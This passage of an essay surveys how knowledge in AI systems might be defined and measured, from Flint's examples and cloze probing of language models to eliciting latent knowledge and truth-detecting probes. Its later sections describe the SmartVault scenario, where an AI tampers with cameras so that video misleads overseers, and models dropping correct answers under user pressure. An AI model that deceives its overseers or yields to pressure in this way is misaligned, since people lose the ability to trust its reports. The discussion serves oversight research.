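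Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first kart takes 10 seconds to complete a left turn that it approaches normally and 13 seconds to complete one that we swap in. Its knowledge score is the difference, 3 seconds. The second kart takes 18 seconds in both cases, so it scores 0. Adding a hard drive that records everything the second kart's sensors detect changes neither its times nor its score, so the test excludes the data recorder.

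The test also works better for language models than the possible-states definition does. If we moved a trained model into a world where Bonn is the capital of Germany, it would answer questions about Germany worse than a model trained there. An untrained model would do equally badly in both worlds, so it would not count as knowing a fact it cannot use.

But the test also counts things that are not knowledge. Suppose we move a kart that has been driving in the rain to a dry track. Its wet brakes make it slower than if it had started there, so it gets a positive score, though it has learned nothing about rain. We could also require that its time in the rain made it better at driving in the rain, which wet brakes would not do. Without such a condition, the test counts any lasting effect of one environment that harms performance in another. The test also requires us to specify what is part of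 the kart and what counts as good driving, so it comes close to breaking Flint's rule against taking agents for granted.

### The ship that sinks with its chart

Flint's own counterexample is a sailing ship whose crew draws an accurate chart of a coastline. The ship sinks before anyone uses the chart or sees a copy. No action ever depends on the chart, so by the fourth definition no knowledge accumulates on board. Yet someone who had boarded the ship would have seen the crew drawing an accurate chart, and Flint thinks it would be strange to deny that this was knowledge.

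A reader called Pattern saw no problem, saying that the crew acquired information and that the knowledge was lost when the ship sank. Flint agreed that this is the natural description, but answered that the definition rules it out, because under the definition the ship never had any knowledge to lose. Saying that the ship might have survived does not help either, because Flint thinks the crew would have been accumulating knowledge as it drew the chart even if the ship had been sailing into a storm that was certain to destroy it.

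This counterexample holds if knowledge requires actual use, but it is much less convincing if knowledge requires only that someone *could* use it. A glass is fragile even if it stays in a cupboard until someone melts it down, because it would have broken if dropped. In the same way, a sailor with the chart could have avoided the rocks in calm weather, however certain the storm was. When a reader of Shah's summary asked why such counterfactuals could not save the definition, another suggested that Flint would not know how to define them with only a closed physical system to work from. That is a real difficulty, but the kidnap test already relies on a counterfactual when it swaps the track under the kart and imagines a turn that isn't there. If that is allowed, it is hard to see why we may not also imagine calm weather for the ship.

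The ship is also a slightly odd example for Flint to rely on. He complained that philosophers who analyze knowledge are too concerned with what words mean, but he rejects the fourth definition because it would be strange not to call the chart knowledge. Carnap would have allowed him to exclude the chart if the resulting concept were fruitful enough.

The robot vacuum provides a better reason not to require use. Suppose it has built an accurate model of human psychology but has never acted on it. If knowledge requires use, the vacuum knows nothing about psychology until it starts to manipulate someone, which is too late for a warning. Flint made this argument in his reply to Pattern, and it doesn't depend on how anyone uses the word "knowledge". But having the information is not enough either, as the vacuum that only records video shows. Flint therefore wants something between having information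 and using it, which he calls "action-readiness".

### Whether readiness needs a reader

Several readers argued that readiness depends on who will act. Charlie Steiner said we count the chart as knowledge because we expect maps to be legible to someone nearby, so we would have to model the surrounding people to say what makes it a map. Chris Leong doubted that knowledge independent of any goal would have a nice definition. Flint agreed that knowledge exists with respect to a goal, but asked whether there is really no objective difference between an ordinary rock from space and an alien artifact designed so that any intelligent species could decode the physics written on it.

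There probably is a difference, and one reader came close to stating it by suggesting that we count how many yes-or-no questions about a subject a newcomer could answer by examining an object with limited effort. Flint liked the limit on effort. He compared a chemistry textbook, the journal papers behind it, the raw data behind the papers, and the laboratory equipment that produced the data. A person could in principle answer more questions from each source than from the one before it, but only with more work. Getting answers from the artifact is easy for a very wide range of readers, and getting them from the rock is hard for all of them. This is an objective fact even though it is stated in terms of readers.

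Effort alone is not enough to define knowledge, because some easy questions are hardly worth asking. Flint pointed out that marks on a piece of wood can record the moon's path very simply, yet they are less useful than a textbook on Newtonian mechanics, which has a more complicated format. The definition therefore also needs a way to determine which questions matter, and Flint did not have one.

In a comment, johnswentworth suggests how to do this for a particular agent. A medieval smith who cannot tell two kinds of iron apart has to treat them the same way. If he has a paper whose symbols vary with the iron's composition, and he can read them, he can treat each kind differently. So we could measure knowledge by the choices it makes available. By this measure, the sunken chart counts as knowledge for a sailor, since it would have let him steer differently along different coasts, but the rock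 does not count for anyone who cannot read its electrons.

This breaks Flint's rule because we have to name the agent first. The rule makes sense for someone looking for unknown agents in a shipping container. It is stricter than necessary for the vacuum, because the owner already knows which object is the vacuum and can ask what the vacuum's planning software could do with the stored model. The same is true of a language model, whose developers know which files contain it.

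Shah's summary, which gives no opinion, reports that the series concludes that definitions of this kind "are not tenable". Four counterexamples cannot establish such a general conclusion; they show only that resemblance, two forms of mutual information and actual use do not define knowledge by themselves, at least under Flint's rules. They leave open definitions that combine information with readiness for use, or that name an agent. Flint wrote afterwards that knowledge could not simply be a correspondence between map and territory, but that he did not think that was all there was to say about it.

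### What something was optimized to reflect

A later post, *Teleosemantics!*, proposes that a symbol means whatever some process has optimized it to reflect accurately. This is a theory of meaning and not yet of knowledge, but it handles several of Flint's cases. The crew worked to make the chart match the coast, so the chart is about the coast even if it sinks before anyone reads it. Nothing adjusted the electrons in the rock to match human affairs, so they are not about human affairs, however much information they contain.

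Flint thought the literature on knowledge took for granted that there are subjects with beliefs, but decades earlier other philosophers had tried to explain how a purely physical thing could represent anything. According to *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics*, the most popular approach, which includes Dretske's 1981 work, relied on physical correlations much like those in information theory. In 1984, Ruth Millikan and David Papineau began to use biological function instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that a thing's function, in this sense, is usually what natural selection or a similar process selected it for.

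The standard objection is Swampman, a perfect copy of a human being that forms by chance in a swamp. He would talk and act like anyone else, but nothing has selected or trained his thoughts, so on these theories they seem to be about nothing. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* quotes the reply that his thoughts would still be well explained as optimized to match the world, much as a wish to win explains a grandmaster's moves. This reply makes the theory resemble Dennett's intentional stance and gives up some of the advantage of appealing to an actual history.

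Swampman poses little problem for trained networks, because they have a history, which their developers have usually recorded. It is harder to determine what training optimized them to reflect. A network trained to predict text is optimized to match what people write. People mostly write that Berlin is the capital of Germany because it is, so the network may come to reflect the fact as well as the sentence. But training would have rewarded "Bonn" equally if people had written that instead.

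## A language model completing "The capital of Germany is"

Most researchers who report what a language model knows ask it questions and count the right answers, rather than asking what its training optimized it to reflect. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) turned this practice into a definition that many later papers followed. Under this definition, a model knows a fact if it can fill in the missing word of a sentence that expresses the fact, called a cloze sentence, such as "The capital of Germany is ___".

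Petroni and colleagues took facts from databases that store them as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). For each relation they wrote one template, such as "[S] was born in [O]", and had each model rank about 21,000 candidate words for the object. BERT-large, the best model they tested, ranked the right word first for 32% of some 34,000 facts from Wikidata, and for 74.5% of facts with one-to-one relations such as "capital of". A conventional fact-extraction program did only slightly better overall (34%), even though the researchers gave it sentences that stated the facts.

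The definition is exact, easy to apply and still in use. According to *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025), researchers most commonly say that a model knows something if it correctly answers the corresponding question. But Petroni and colleagues themselves warned that BERT might have learned only which words tend to occur together. It also did better on facts whose object appeared often in its training text, as we would expect if it sometimes answered "Berlin" because Berlin was the German city mentioned most often there.

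### One wording or every wording

Because the choice of template affects the score, Petroni and colleagues argued that one template gives a lower bound on what a model knows, since another might draw out an answer that the first missed. Similarly, a database query for "is-working-for" returns nothing if the relation is named "works-for". This argument accounts for facts that the test misses but not for right answers that the model reached by luck, so the score may also be too high.

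Fierro and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg". Whether the model counts as knowing the capital then depends on which sentence the researcher chose.

The choice makes a large difference in practice. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) collected 328 templates for 38 relations to ask for each fact in several ways. BERT-large found the right answer for 65.7% of the facts on at least one wording, 48.1% on the original wording, and 29.5% on every wording. They made the task easier by limiting the candidates to suitable words, such as cities for a birthplace.

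Giving the same answer every time isn't knowledge either. A program that always gave the most common answer for a relation would be perfectly consistent but right 23% of the time in this test. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) found that multilingual models were about as consistent as BERT in English but considerably less consistent in other languages, so a claim that a model knows something may need to specify the language.

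Two other changes to the sentence cause trouble for models. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) describes tests that insert "not" into the sentence or put a misleading word before it, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". Elazar and colleagues report that models of that period tended to produce both a fact and its negation. A person who said both that birds can fly and that birds cannot fly would not get credit for the true statement.

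One response is to build the requirement into the definition of knowledge. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) defines knowledge as stored information abstracted from the form in which the model encountered it. Under this definition, a model that can only reproduce the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" has memorized the sentence, while a model that can use the fact in different contexts knows it.

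Even a model that completes every wording of the sentence correctly may get related facts wrong. Fierro and colleagues ask whether a model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that he lives in Miami. The example is not clear-cut, because a footballer can live in another town and drive to work. But if a model answered that he lives in Barcelona, we would have some reason to doubt that it knew he plays for Inter Miami.

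### Five definitions for a language model

Fierro and colleagues restate five philosophical accounts of knowledge as conditions on a language model M and a proposition p.

On the *true belief* account, taken from Crispin Sartwell, M knows p if p is true and M believes it. To believe p, M must give "Berlin" high confidence compared with alternatives such as "Hamburg" and "Munich". M must also believe everything that follows from p, and nothing that implies p is false. Sartwell needs these conditions to exclude lucky guesses, which he thinks are not beliefs because a belief exists only within a system of related beliefs. The matching research practice is the cloze test, but it checks only p and not the related beliefs. Some researchers have added a "belief bank", a component that records a model's answers and works out which to change to make them consistent. This comes closer to testing Sartwell's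 conditions, but it checks only a sample of p's consequences.

The *justified true belief* account says that M knows p if p is true, M believes it, and M or its route to p is partly interpretable. Researchers could supply the justification by tracing an answer to the training text behind it, asking for step-by-step reasoning, or requiring citations. None of these methods shows by itself that the justification is the reason for the answer, since a model can produce a reasonable argument for "Berlin" by a different process from the one that produced the answer.

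Fierro and colleagues attribute this account to Robert Nozick, which is odd because philosophers usually read Nozick as having replaced justification with what he called tracking. On that view, someone knows that Berlin is the capital if it is true, they believe it, they would not believe it if it were false, and they would still believe it if circumstances were slightly different but it were still true. They also write in a footnote that Gettier challenged Nozick's definition in 1963, but Nozick published his account in 1981, partly in response to the problem Gettier had raised.

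The mix-up matters because tracking and justification suggest different tests. Varying the wording is a rough test of whether the model would still answer "Berlin" in slightly different circumstances. To test whether its answer would change if the fact were different, researchers could use facts that have changed. Kazakhstan renamed its capital from Astana to Nur-Sultan in 2019 and back in 2022, so they could compare models whose training text ends at different dates. If the models gave the same name regardless of date, a fluent rationale would not help them pass this test.

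The third account treats knowledge as *primitive*, which means we cannot break it down into belief and other parts. Fierro and colleagues take this to mean that a model M knows p if p is in its "knowledge bank". If the bank contains whatever M outputs, then M knows everything it says, including that Hamburg is the capital. If the bank has to be a separate component, researchers must find it. They have looked for where networks store facts and have inserted special layers to hold them, but in 2024 Fierro and colleagues knew of no one who had identified a component that holds knowledge rather than mere belief.

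They base this account on Timothy Williamson and describe him as a relativist for whom the truth of p depends on the agent. Williamson does hold that knowledge is basic and explains belief, not the other way round. But on the standard reading he is not a relativist, and he thinks knowing is a state one can be in only towards truths. Their version explicitly drops the rule that what is known is true, so we learn little about Williamson's view by rejecting it.

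On Linda Zagzebski's *virtue* account, knowledge is belief that arises from acts of intellectual virtue, which aim at truth and reach it for that reason. She describes a judge who follows an impeccable procedure but convicts the wrong man. Someone then secretly swaps the prisoner for the real killer, so the judge sentences the right man only by accident. For a model M to know p, Fierro and colleagues require that p is true, that M believes p, and that only truthfulness motivates the cause of the belief. It is hard to say what could count as such a motive in a network trained to predict text. The closest thing researchers do is try to separate recall from guessing. Biran and colleagues, for instance, discard any fact that a model still gets right after they remove an essential part of the question.

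On the *predictive* account, which Fierro and colleagues draw from J. L. Austin, M knows p if M probably has the true belief and probably gets the relevant consequences right. Researchers who edit facts inside models already test something like this. If they change which team a model names as Messi's, they check whether its answers about his league and the country where he lives also change. Checking only the relevant consequences is more realistic than checking all of them, but somebody has to decide which ones are relevant.

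### One model, several verdicts

The definitions can give different verdicts on the same model. Suppose a researcher tests whether a model knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany and gets these results, all of them invented:

| Test | Invented result |
|---|---|
| The usual sentence | "Berlin" |
| Ten different wordings | "Berlin" nine times, "Hamburg" once |
| Twenty statements that follow from the fact with some basic geography | 18 right |
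| The 12 of those statements that matter to a travel assistant | 12 right |
| A request for a rationale | Correctly cites the 1990 treaty that names Berlin as the capital |
| Ten wordings with a nonsense word in place of "capital" | "Berlin" eight times |

The two errors are that the model denies that Germany's capital is also a federal state and that its mayor heads a state government.

The model knows the capital under the cloze definition. It does not know it under the true-belief definition, because it misses two consequences and once names another city. It does know it under the justified-belief definition, because its confidence is high and its rationale is correct. Under the primitive definition, either the model knows both that the capital is Berlin and that it is Hamburg, or the question cannot be settled until someone finds the knowledge bank.

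The model probably fails the virtue definition, because it outputs "Berlin" even when the prompt doesn't ask for a capital. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because a German schoolchild who heard "The flurb of Germany is" might also guess "Berlin" and would still know the capital. Biran and colleagues' method of removing suspicious answers may therefore remove some good ones too.

The predictive definition gives different answers for different uses. Fierro and colleagues mention 95% as a possible threshold for the relevant consequences. The model gets 100% on the 12 statements that a travel assistant needs, so it knows the capital for that purpose. For a civics tutor that needs all 20, it gets 90% and doesn't know the capital, though the model hasn't changed. This is awkward if knowledge is supposed to be a fact about the model alone, but less so for a developer who wants to know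 what she can safely use the model for.

### What philosophers and computer scientists prefer

Fierro and colleagues also asked the philosophers and computer scientists in their survey about these definitions. They recruited unpaid volunteers through mailing lists for both fields and for research groups, and through contacts at other universities. After answering questions about their background, respondents read about a scientist who establishes, through forensic and DNA analysis, that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*. They then rated five statements about knowledge, one for each definition, from 1 (disagree completely) to 5 (agree completely). In the table, ratings of 1 and 2 count as disagreement, and ratings of 4 and 5 count as agreement.

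| Definition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as primitive | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Predictive usefulness | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

Nobody yet knows how to test a language model against the definition that did best overall, and most philosophers rejected the definition that Fierro and colleagues consider closest to current research practice.

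The last questions were about machines. As we saw earlier, respondents were more willing to attribute knowledge to non-human entities in general than to current language models. Only 33% of the philosophers and 21% of the computer scientists ruled out that language models could know things in theory. Asked whether knowledge should be defined differently for humans and non-humans, 33% of the philosophers said yes and 30% said the definition should be the same. Among computer scientists, 44% wanted different definitions and 34% wanted the same one. Fierro and colleagues write that computer scientists "generally" want different definitions, which overstates the result, since 44% is less than half.

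The ratings have some problems besides the small sample. For brevity, the statement about true belief left out the coherence conditions, so the philosophers may have rejected a weaker definition than Sartwell's. The statement about predictive usefulness used the word "useful", and Fierro and colleagues suspect that some people read it as requiring all knowledge to serve a practical goal. The example was about a human scientist, and someone could reasonably want virtue from a Shakespeare scholar but be satisfied with reliable predictions from a chatbot. The volunteers answered in or before 2024, so their views on what models know "now" are about models that are long out of date.

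### Testing the platypus

Fierro and colleagues also propose a test protocol for each definition except the primitive one, which they advise against using. For true belief, the researcher measures the model's confidence in p, in a large sample of p's consequences, and in statements that conflict with p. For justified belief, the researcher checks the model's confidence in p and either finds training text that states p or verifies the model's reasoning step by step. For virtue, the researcher might show, perhaps with a probe, that the model can tell reliable training text from unreliable text, and also show that its answer came from reliable text. The predictive protocol repeats the true-belief tests but covers only the relevant consequences and tolerates some errors.

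Fierro and colleagues try three of these on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with the proposition that platypuses are mammals. The model answers that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that they lay eggs and that mammals do not. Fierro and colleagues combine the two answers about eggs into a statement implying that platypuses are not mammals, and conclude that the model fails the true-belief test. But when asked to explain step by step, the model correctly explains why an egg-laying animal can still be a mammal, so it has justified belief. It also passes the predictive test, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is right about nearly all mammals.

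Failing the model for its two answers about eggs is rather harsh, since a biology teacher might well give both. "Mammals do not lay eggs" can be a generalization that allows exceptions, just as people say that dogs have four legs without meaning that a three-legged dog is not a dog.

The strict test has a worse problem. In standard logic, a contradiction implies every statement. If we combine a model's answers, as Fierro and colleagues do, then a model that gives two different birth years for one obscure footballer has beliefs that imply Berlin is not the capital of Germany. A single inconsistency would therefore mean that the model knows nothing. Nearly all people would know nothing either, since nearly all have some inconsistent beliefs. This is a good reason to restrict the test to relevant consequences, as the predictive definition does, even though it is hard to say which ones are relevant.

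### Consistency in newer models

Most of these results come from old models, but wording still matters for newer ones. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, lists sensitivity to wording among the limitations that recur across generations, though OpenAI reports that GPT-5 makes things up less often. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) tested whether models give different facts to people from different demographic groups. Grok-4, Grok-3 and GPT-5, all leading models at the time, were the most consistent, but newer or larger models were not more consistent in general. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than the older, smaller Claude Haiku 3.5.

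Contradicting a model is a tougher test than rewording the question. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, asked eight small open models 1,500 factual questions. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly in two different wordings, which left 313 for the best model, Llama 3.2 3B. The user then contradicted the model, insisted on a particular false answer, and appealed to an authority. Each model adopted the false answer in between 52% and 96% of cases.

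The models may still have known the answers they abandoned. When Dutta and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B again about the cases where it had given in, it was right 89% of the time in a fresh conversation but only 8% of the time in the same conversation. A small DeepSeek model gave in about as often but was right every time when asked again in the same conversation. The questions were worded somewhat differently in the two conditions, but in a tighter comparison of 46 cases, Llama was still right 42 times with a neutral history and only 16 times with the full argument in view. People also give in to a confident colleague without forgetting what they know. A model's answers under pressure are therefore good evidence of whether a user can rely on it but poor evidence of what information it has, which later work tries to read from its internal states.

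A model may also accept a sentence but not what follows from it. If it accepts "A golden retriever is a dog", it should also accept "A golden retriever is a mammal". In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested this on models trained to predict text but not to act as chatbots. They used the models' word probabilities to estimate whether each model accepted each sentence, then counted how often it respected the implication better than chance. The smallest Gemma 3 model did so in 80% of cases, but the largest they tested, with 12 billion parameters, did so in only 45%. Larger Llama and Qwen models also did worse than smaller ones.

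This looks alarming, but the arithmetic suggests caution. A model violates the implication if it accepts the premise and rejects the conclusion, so the probability that it respects the implication is:

1 − P(premise) × (1 − P(conclusion))

Someone who tossed a coin for each sentence would respect the implication from "dog" to "mammal" with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large model accepts "dog" with probability 0.9 and "mammal" with probability 0.5. It scores 0.55, which is worse than chance. A small model that accepts "mammal" with the same probability but "dog" with only 0.1 scores 0.95, so a model can pass because it doesn't know the premise is true. A good predictor of text may also give "mammal" a low probability because people rarely describe golden retrievers that way. Richardson and colleagues say that their result does not show that larger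 models reason worse overall.

The models also did badly on constraints that this excuse doesn't cover. They should accept exactly one of "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", but the largest Qwen model beat chance on only 13% of such pairs. This result still depends on treating a word's probability as a measure of belief.

### How later researchers use the definitions

*KScope* (2025) replaces the choice between knowing and not knowing with five categories, based on the range of answers a model gives to a question. A model that reliably says "Berlin" has consistent correct knowledge, and one that wavers between "Berlin" and "Hamburg" has conflicting correct knowledge. A model that reliably says "Hamburg" has "consistent wrong knowledge", and one that wavers between wrong answers has conflicting wrong knowledge. If a model favors no answer, its knowledge is classed as absent. These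 categories are useful because a developer might fix a wavering model differently from one with a settled error. But "wrong knowledge" is a contradiction in the ordinary sense of "knowledge", and "wrong belief" would have been clearer.

*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) proposes measuring a model's credibility by how consistently it answers a question across different contexts. This resembles the possible-states definition for networks, with varied prompts in place of possible histories. Unlike that definition, it does not guarantee truth, since a model that said "Hamburg" in every context would look fully credible.

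Sarkar and Saha (2025), in *Bridging AI and Carbon Capture*, adopt Fierro and colleagues' predictive definition for a test about ionic liquids, salts that can absorb carbon dioxide. They gave three small models a claim and a list of statements, and asked which statements the claim depends on. Rewording the right options barely changed the models' scores. But when every option was wrong and the right response was "none of the above", the scores fell sharply, which a test that only rewords questions would have missed. On a scale from 0 to 100, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66 to 30 and Mistral 7B from 55 to 1.5, even with wrong options that common sense could rule out.

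Sarkar and Saha also describe true-belief knowledge as the ability to recall an answer. This drops the coherence conditions that Fierro and colleagues had taken from Sartwell a year earlier, which distinguished the definition from a cloze test. Lipton and Steinhardt's worry about technical definitions of familiar words seems justified here.

### What the word promises

Another objection applies whichever of these definitions we choose. If a friend tells you that Mia knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany, you expect her to be able to find the capital on a map that shows Berlin, correct someone who says it is Munich, and realize that an embassy appointment in the German capital means a trip to Berlin. Nobody could list everything you expect of her. According to the objection, "knows" attributes this broad disposition to her, and one right answer justifies the word only if we can rule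 out other explanations, such as that she was repeating a phrase she had heard.

With people we can often rule these out, because we know from long experience which abilities go together. When a child who can count makes a mistake, we can usually find a reason, such as too many blocks or tiredness. Language models fail in ways that our experience with people doesn't lead us to expect. A chemist who could pick out the right statements about ionic liquids, however they were phrased, would not normally accept absurd ones when the right ones were missing from the list.

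The same is true of which facts a model keeps when an observation conflicts with them. Philosophers influenced by W. V. Quine compare our beliefs to a web, with well-supported general facts near the center, and expect us to question an odd observation before we give up those facts. Kim and Thorne (2024), in *Epistemology of Language Models*, gave models 1,709 observations that conflict with a general fact. When asked to choose the better explanation, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose the one that kept the general fact about 80% of the time. But when asked which statement to revise, models often chose the general fact. For example, given an observation that a kidney was not in the abdomen, GPT-4 chose to revise the fact that kidneys are in the abdomen rather than the assumption that nobody had made a mistake. A person with firm beliefs about these facts would probably keep them in both answers. These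 models are old, and some of the "general facts" have exceptions, but a single factual question would not have revealed the inconsistency.

The objection is strong against anyone who infers knowledge from a single completion. It does not show that a machine could never have the broad disposition, and it weakens as models become more predictable. It also applies less to researchers who test for the disposition directly. According to *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), Herrmann and Levinstein argue that we should attribute beliefs to a model only if it meets standards of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Applying these standards to the capital of Germany would mean checking whether the model relies on the fact when it plans a trip or corrects a map, as well as whether it can complete the sentence.

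Austin, whom Fierro and colleagues cite for the predictive definition, is better known for comparing "I know" with "I promise". Saying "I know" gives other people your word that they can rely on what you tell them. A language model's developer can make a smaller promise by reporting test results, for example that the model named the right capital in nine of ten English wordings but usually abandoned that answer when a user insisted on another city.

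## Facts a model may hold but not state

A model's answers may not reflect all the information it has. The Llama model that accepted false answers from an insistent user could still give most of the correct ones in a fresh conversation, so the researchers could get them by asking again. Safety researchers worry about systems for which asking again would not help, because they were trained to give answers that look right to people who can't check them.

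*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, in which an AI system protects a diamond. The system's predictor uses the camera's video so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. People have to judge many of these plans by the video because the actions are too complicated to follow. But a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake, or tampers with the camera, can produce a video that looks just as good as if the diamond were safe. More cameras would help only until the search found a plan that made every video look good without keeping the diamond safe.

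To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to account for the tampering, so Christiano and colleagues say it "knows" the camera is no longer showing the room. They call this knowledge *latent* because it does not appear in the video, which is the predictor's only output. They want to add a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

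The reporter is hard to train because people can supply correct answers only for situations they understand. At least two kinds of reporter would give all of those answers. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal state into human terms, while a *human simulator* predicts what a person who saw the video would believe. When the camera shows a fake diamond, the direct translator reports that the real diamond is gone, but the human simulator reports that it is there. If the people who label the examples make any mistakes, training will favor the human simulator because it reproduces them.

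Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of "know" and don't expect one until the problem is solved. They offer seven informal criteria that together strongly suggest a system knew a better answer than the one it gave. For example, the question must be about something definite in the world, and the system must understand how people use the relevant words. The most useful for our purposes is that some feature of the system's computation robustly correlates with the fact, and that this correlation helps the system do its task better. They do not claim that knowledge requires any of these criteria, and they leave doubtful cases to human judgment.

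This definition is much less exact than those for networked processors, but it suits its purpose. If "the model knows" meant only that the model answers correctly when asked, as in the cloze definition, the predictor would know nothing about the missing diamond as long as its reporter's output was that all was well. The criterion of doing better at a task also excludes Flint's data recorder, because its stored images don't improve anything it does.

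### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, made the first well-known attempt to find latent knowledge in real language models. They wanted a probe that could learn to separate true statements from false ones without labels, because people may one day not know which statements are true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be correct answers to a clear yes-or-no question.

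They begin with questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and make two copies of each, one answered "Yes" and one answered "No". They feed both copies to the model and record its activations. From these they subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" copies or all the "No" copies, so that the probe can't simply detect which word was added. The probe then turns the activations for each copy into a probability that the copy is true. If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" copy and p⁻ the probability for the "No" copy, the loss for one question is:

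loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

Training adjusts the probe to minimize the average loss over all questions. The first term is large if the two probabilities do not add up to 1. A probe that always output 0.5 would make that term zero, so the second term penalizes outputs near 0.5. Here are some invented values for the question "Is Berlin the capital of Germany?"

| p⁺ ("Yes") | p⁻ ("No") | First term | Second term | Loss |
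|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Burns and colleagues average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ to get a single answer. In the first row this gives 0.85, which counts as a yes. The last row has the same loss but the opposite answer, so the loss cannot distinguish a probe that detects truth from one that detects falsehood. In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, though they also describe a way to choose without knowing the correct answers.

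They tested the method on ten sets of questions. Averaged over five models, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%, so the new method missed a good deal of what was there to find. (They left a sixth model out of the averages because its developers had trained it on most of the same data.)

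Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to encourage more wrong answers. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The information was therefore still in UnifiedQA's activations when its answers got worse, which is some evidence that a model's output may differ from what a probe can read from its activations.

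### Bananas, sheds and Alice

It is harder to show that the probe had found knowledge. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that features unrelated to truth can produce an equally low loss. Such a feature can be any property that divides the questions into two groups, such as whether a question contains an even number of letters. A probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question with an even number, and the reverse for every other question. The two probabilities always add up to 1, so the probe is consistent, and the smaller one is always 0, so it is confident. Its loss is therefore zero, although its answers depend only on the number of letters.

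The proof shows only that such probes can exist, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to see whether training would find them. They trained probes that were supposed to classify film reviews as positive or negative, after adding the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as chance. Many of the probes had instead learned to distinguish perfectly between prompts ending in "Banana" and those ending in "Shed".

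Nobody would add such words to a real prompt, so another experiment used a more natural one. It introduced Alice, an expert whose opinion everyone copies, and gave her opinion, chosen at random, on whether the review was positive. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion, and their predictions depended little on the review. In a further experiment, the prompt described only Alice's general outlook, in the same words each time, and nearly half of the probes still learned her opinion on the relevant examples.

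A probe that outputs Alice's opinion is rather like the human simulator in the vault, since both track what someone in the situation believes rather than what is true. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same trouble separating a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates. However, Chinchilla's activations still distinguished positive reviews from negative ones, though less prominently than they distinguished Alice's two opinions, so the results do not show that the model lacked the information.

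Giving the probe correct answers to learn from does not avoid the problem. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on statements labelled true or false and reported high accuracy. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested this method and contrast-consistent search, and found that both failed to generalize in very basic ways. The results come from Meta's LLaMA 30b, according to their summary, *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*. Azaria and Mitchell's data included sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" but no negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, adding negated sentences reduced the probes' accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had trained on other negated sentences.

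A probe with such results can't be detecting truth. Levinstein and Herrmann also object more generally that we can train and test a probe only on statements whose truth we are sure of, and most of those are also easy to verify online and believed by most people in the West. A probe that detected either of these other properties instead of truth would do equally well on the test. We would notice the difference only where a widely held belief was false, which is where we would most want the probe to work.

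### Four standards for calling a state a belief

In a later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the same two philosophers, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), propose four standards for what a probe should look for: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. An internal state can meet each standard to some degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief. They look inside the model because the usual ways to find out what a person believes work badly for a program. For instance, we can ask a person to bet on whether it will rain, but a model can't collect its winnings and may not care about them.

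*Accuracy* means that the state should mostly match the truth on subjects where we expect the model to be right. We attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain why it succeeds, and true beliefs would help explain that. Contrast-consistent search does moderately well here, with 71% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

*Coherence* requires that the state fit together across related sentences. If the probe labels "Berlin is the capital of Germany" as true, it should label the negation as false, and it should give "the cup is to the right of the dog" the same label as "the dog is to the left of the cup". We can check this without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but if the model's state is coherent, the probe should not label both "the number is even" and "the number is odd" as true. Burns and colleagues trained their probe for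 a simple kind of coherence, but it was still fragile when Levinstein and Herrmann rephrased sentences with negations.

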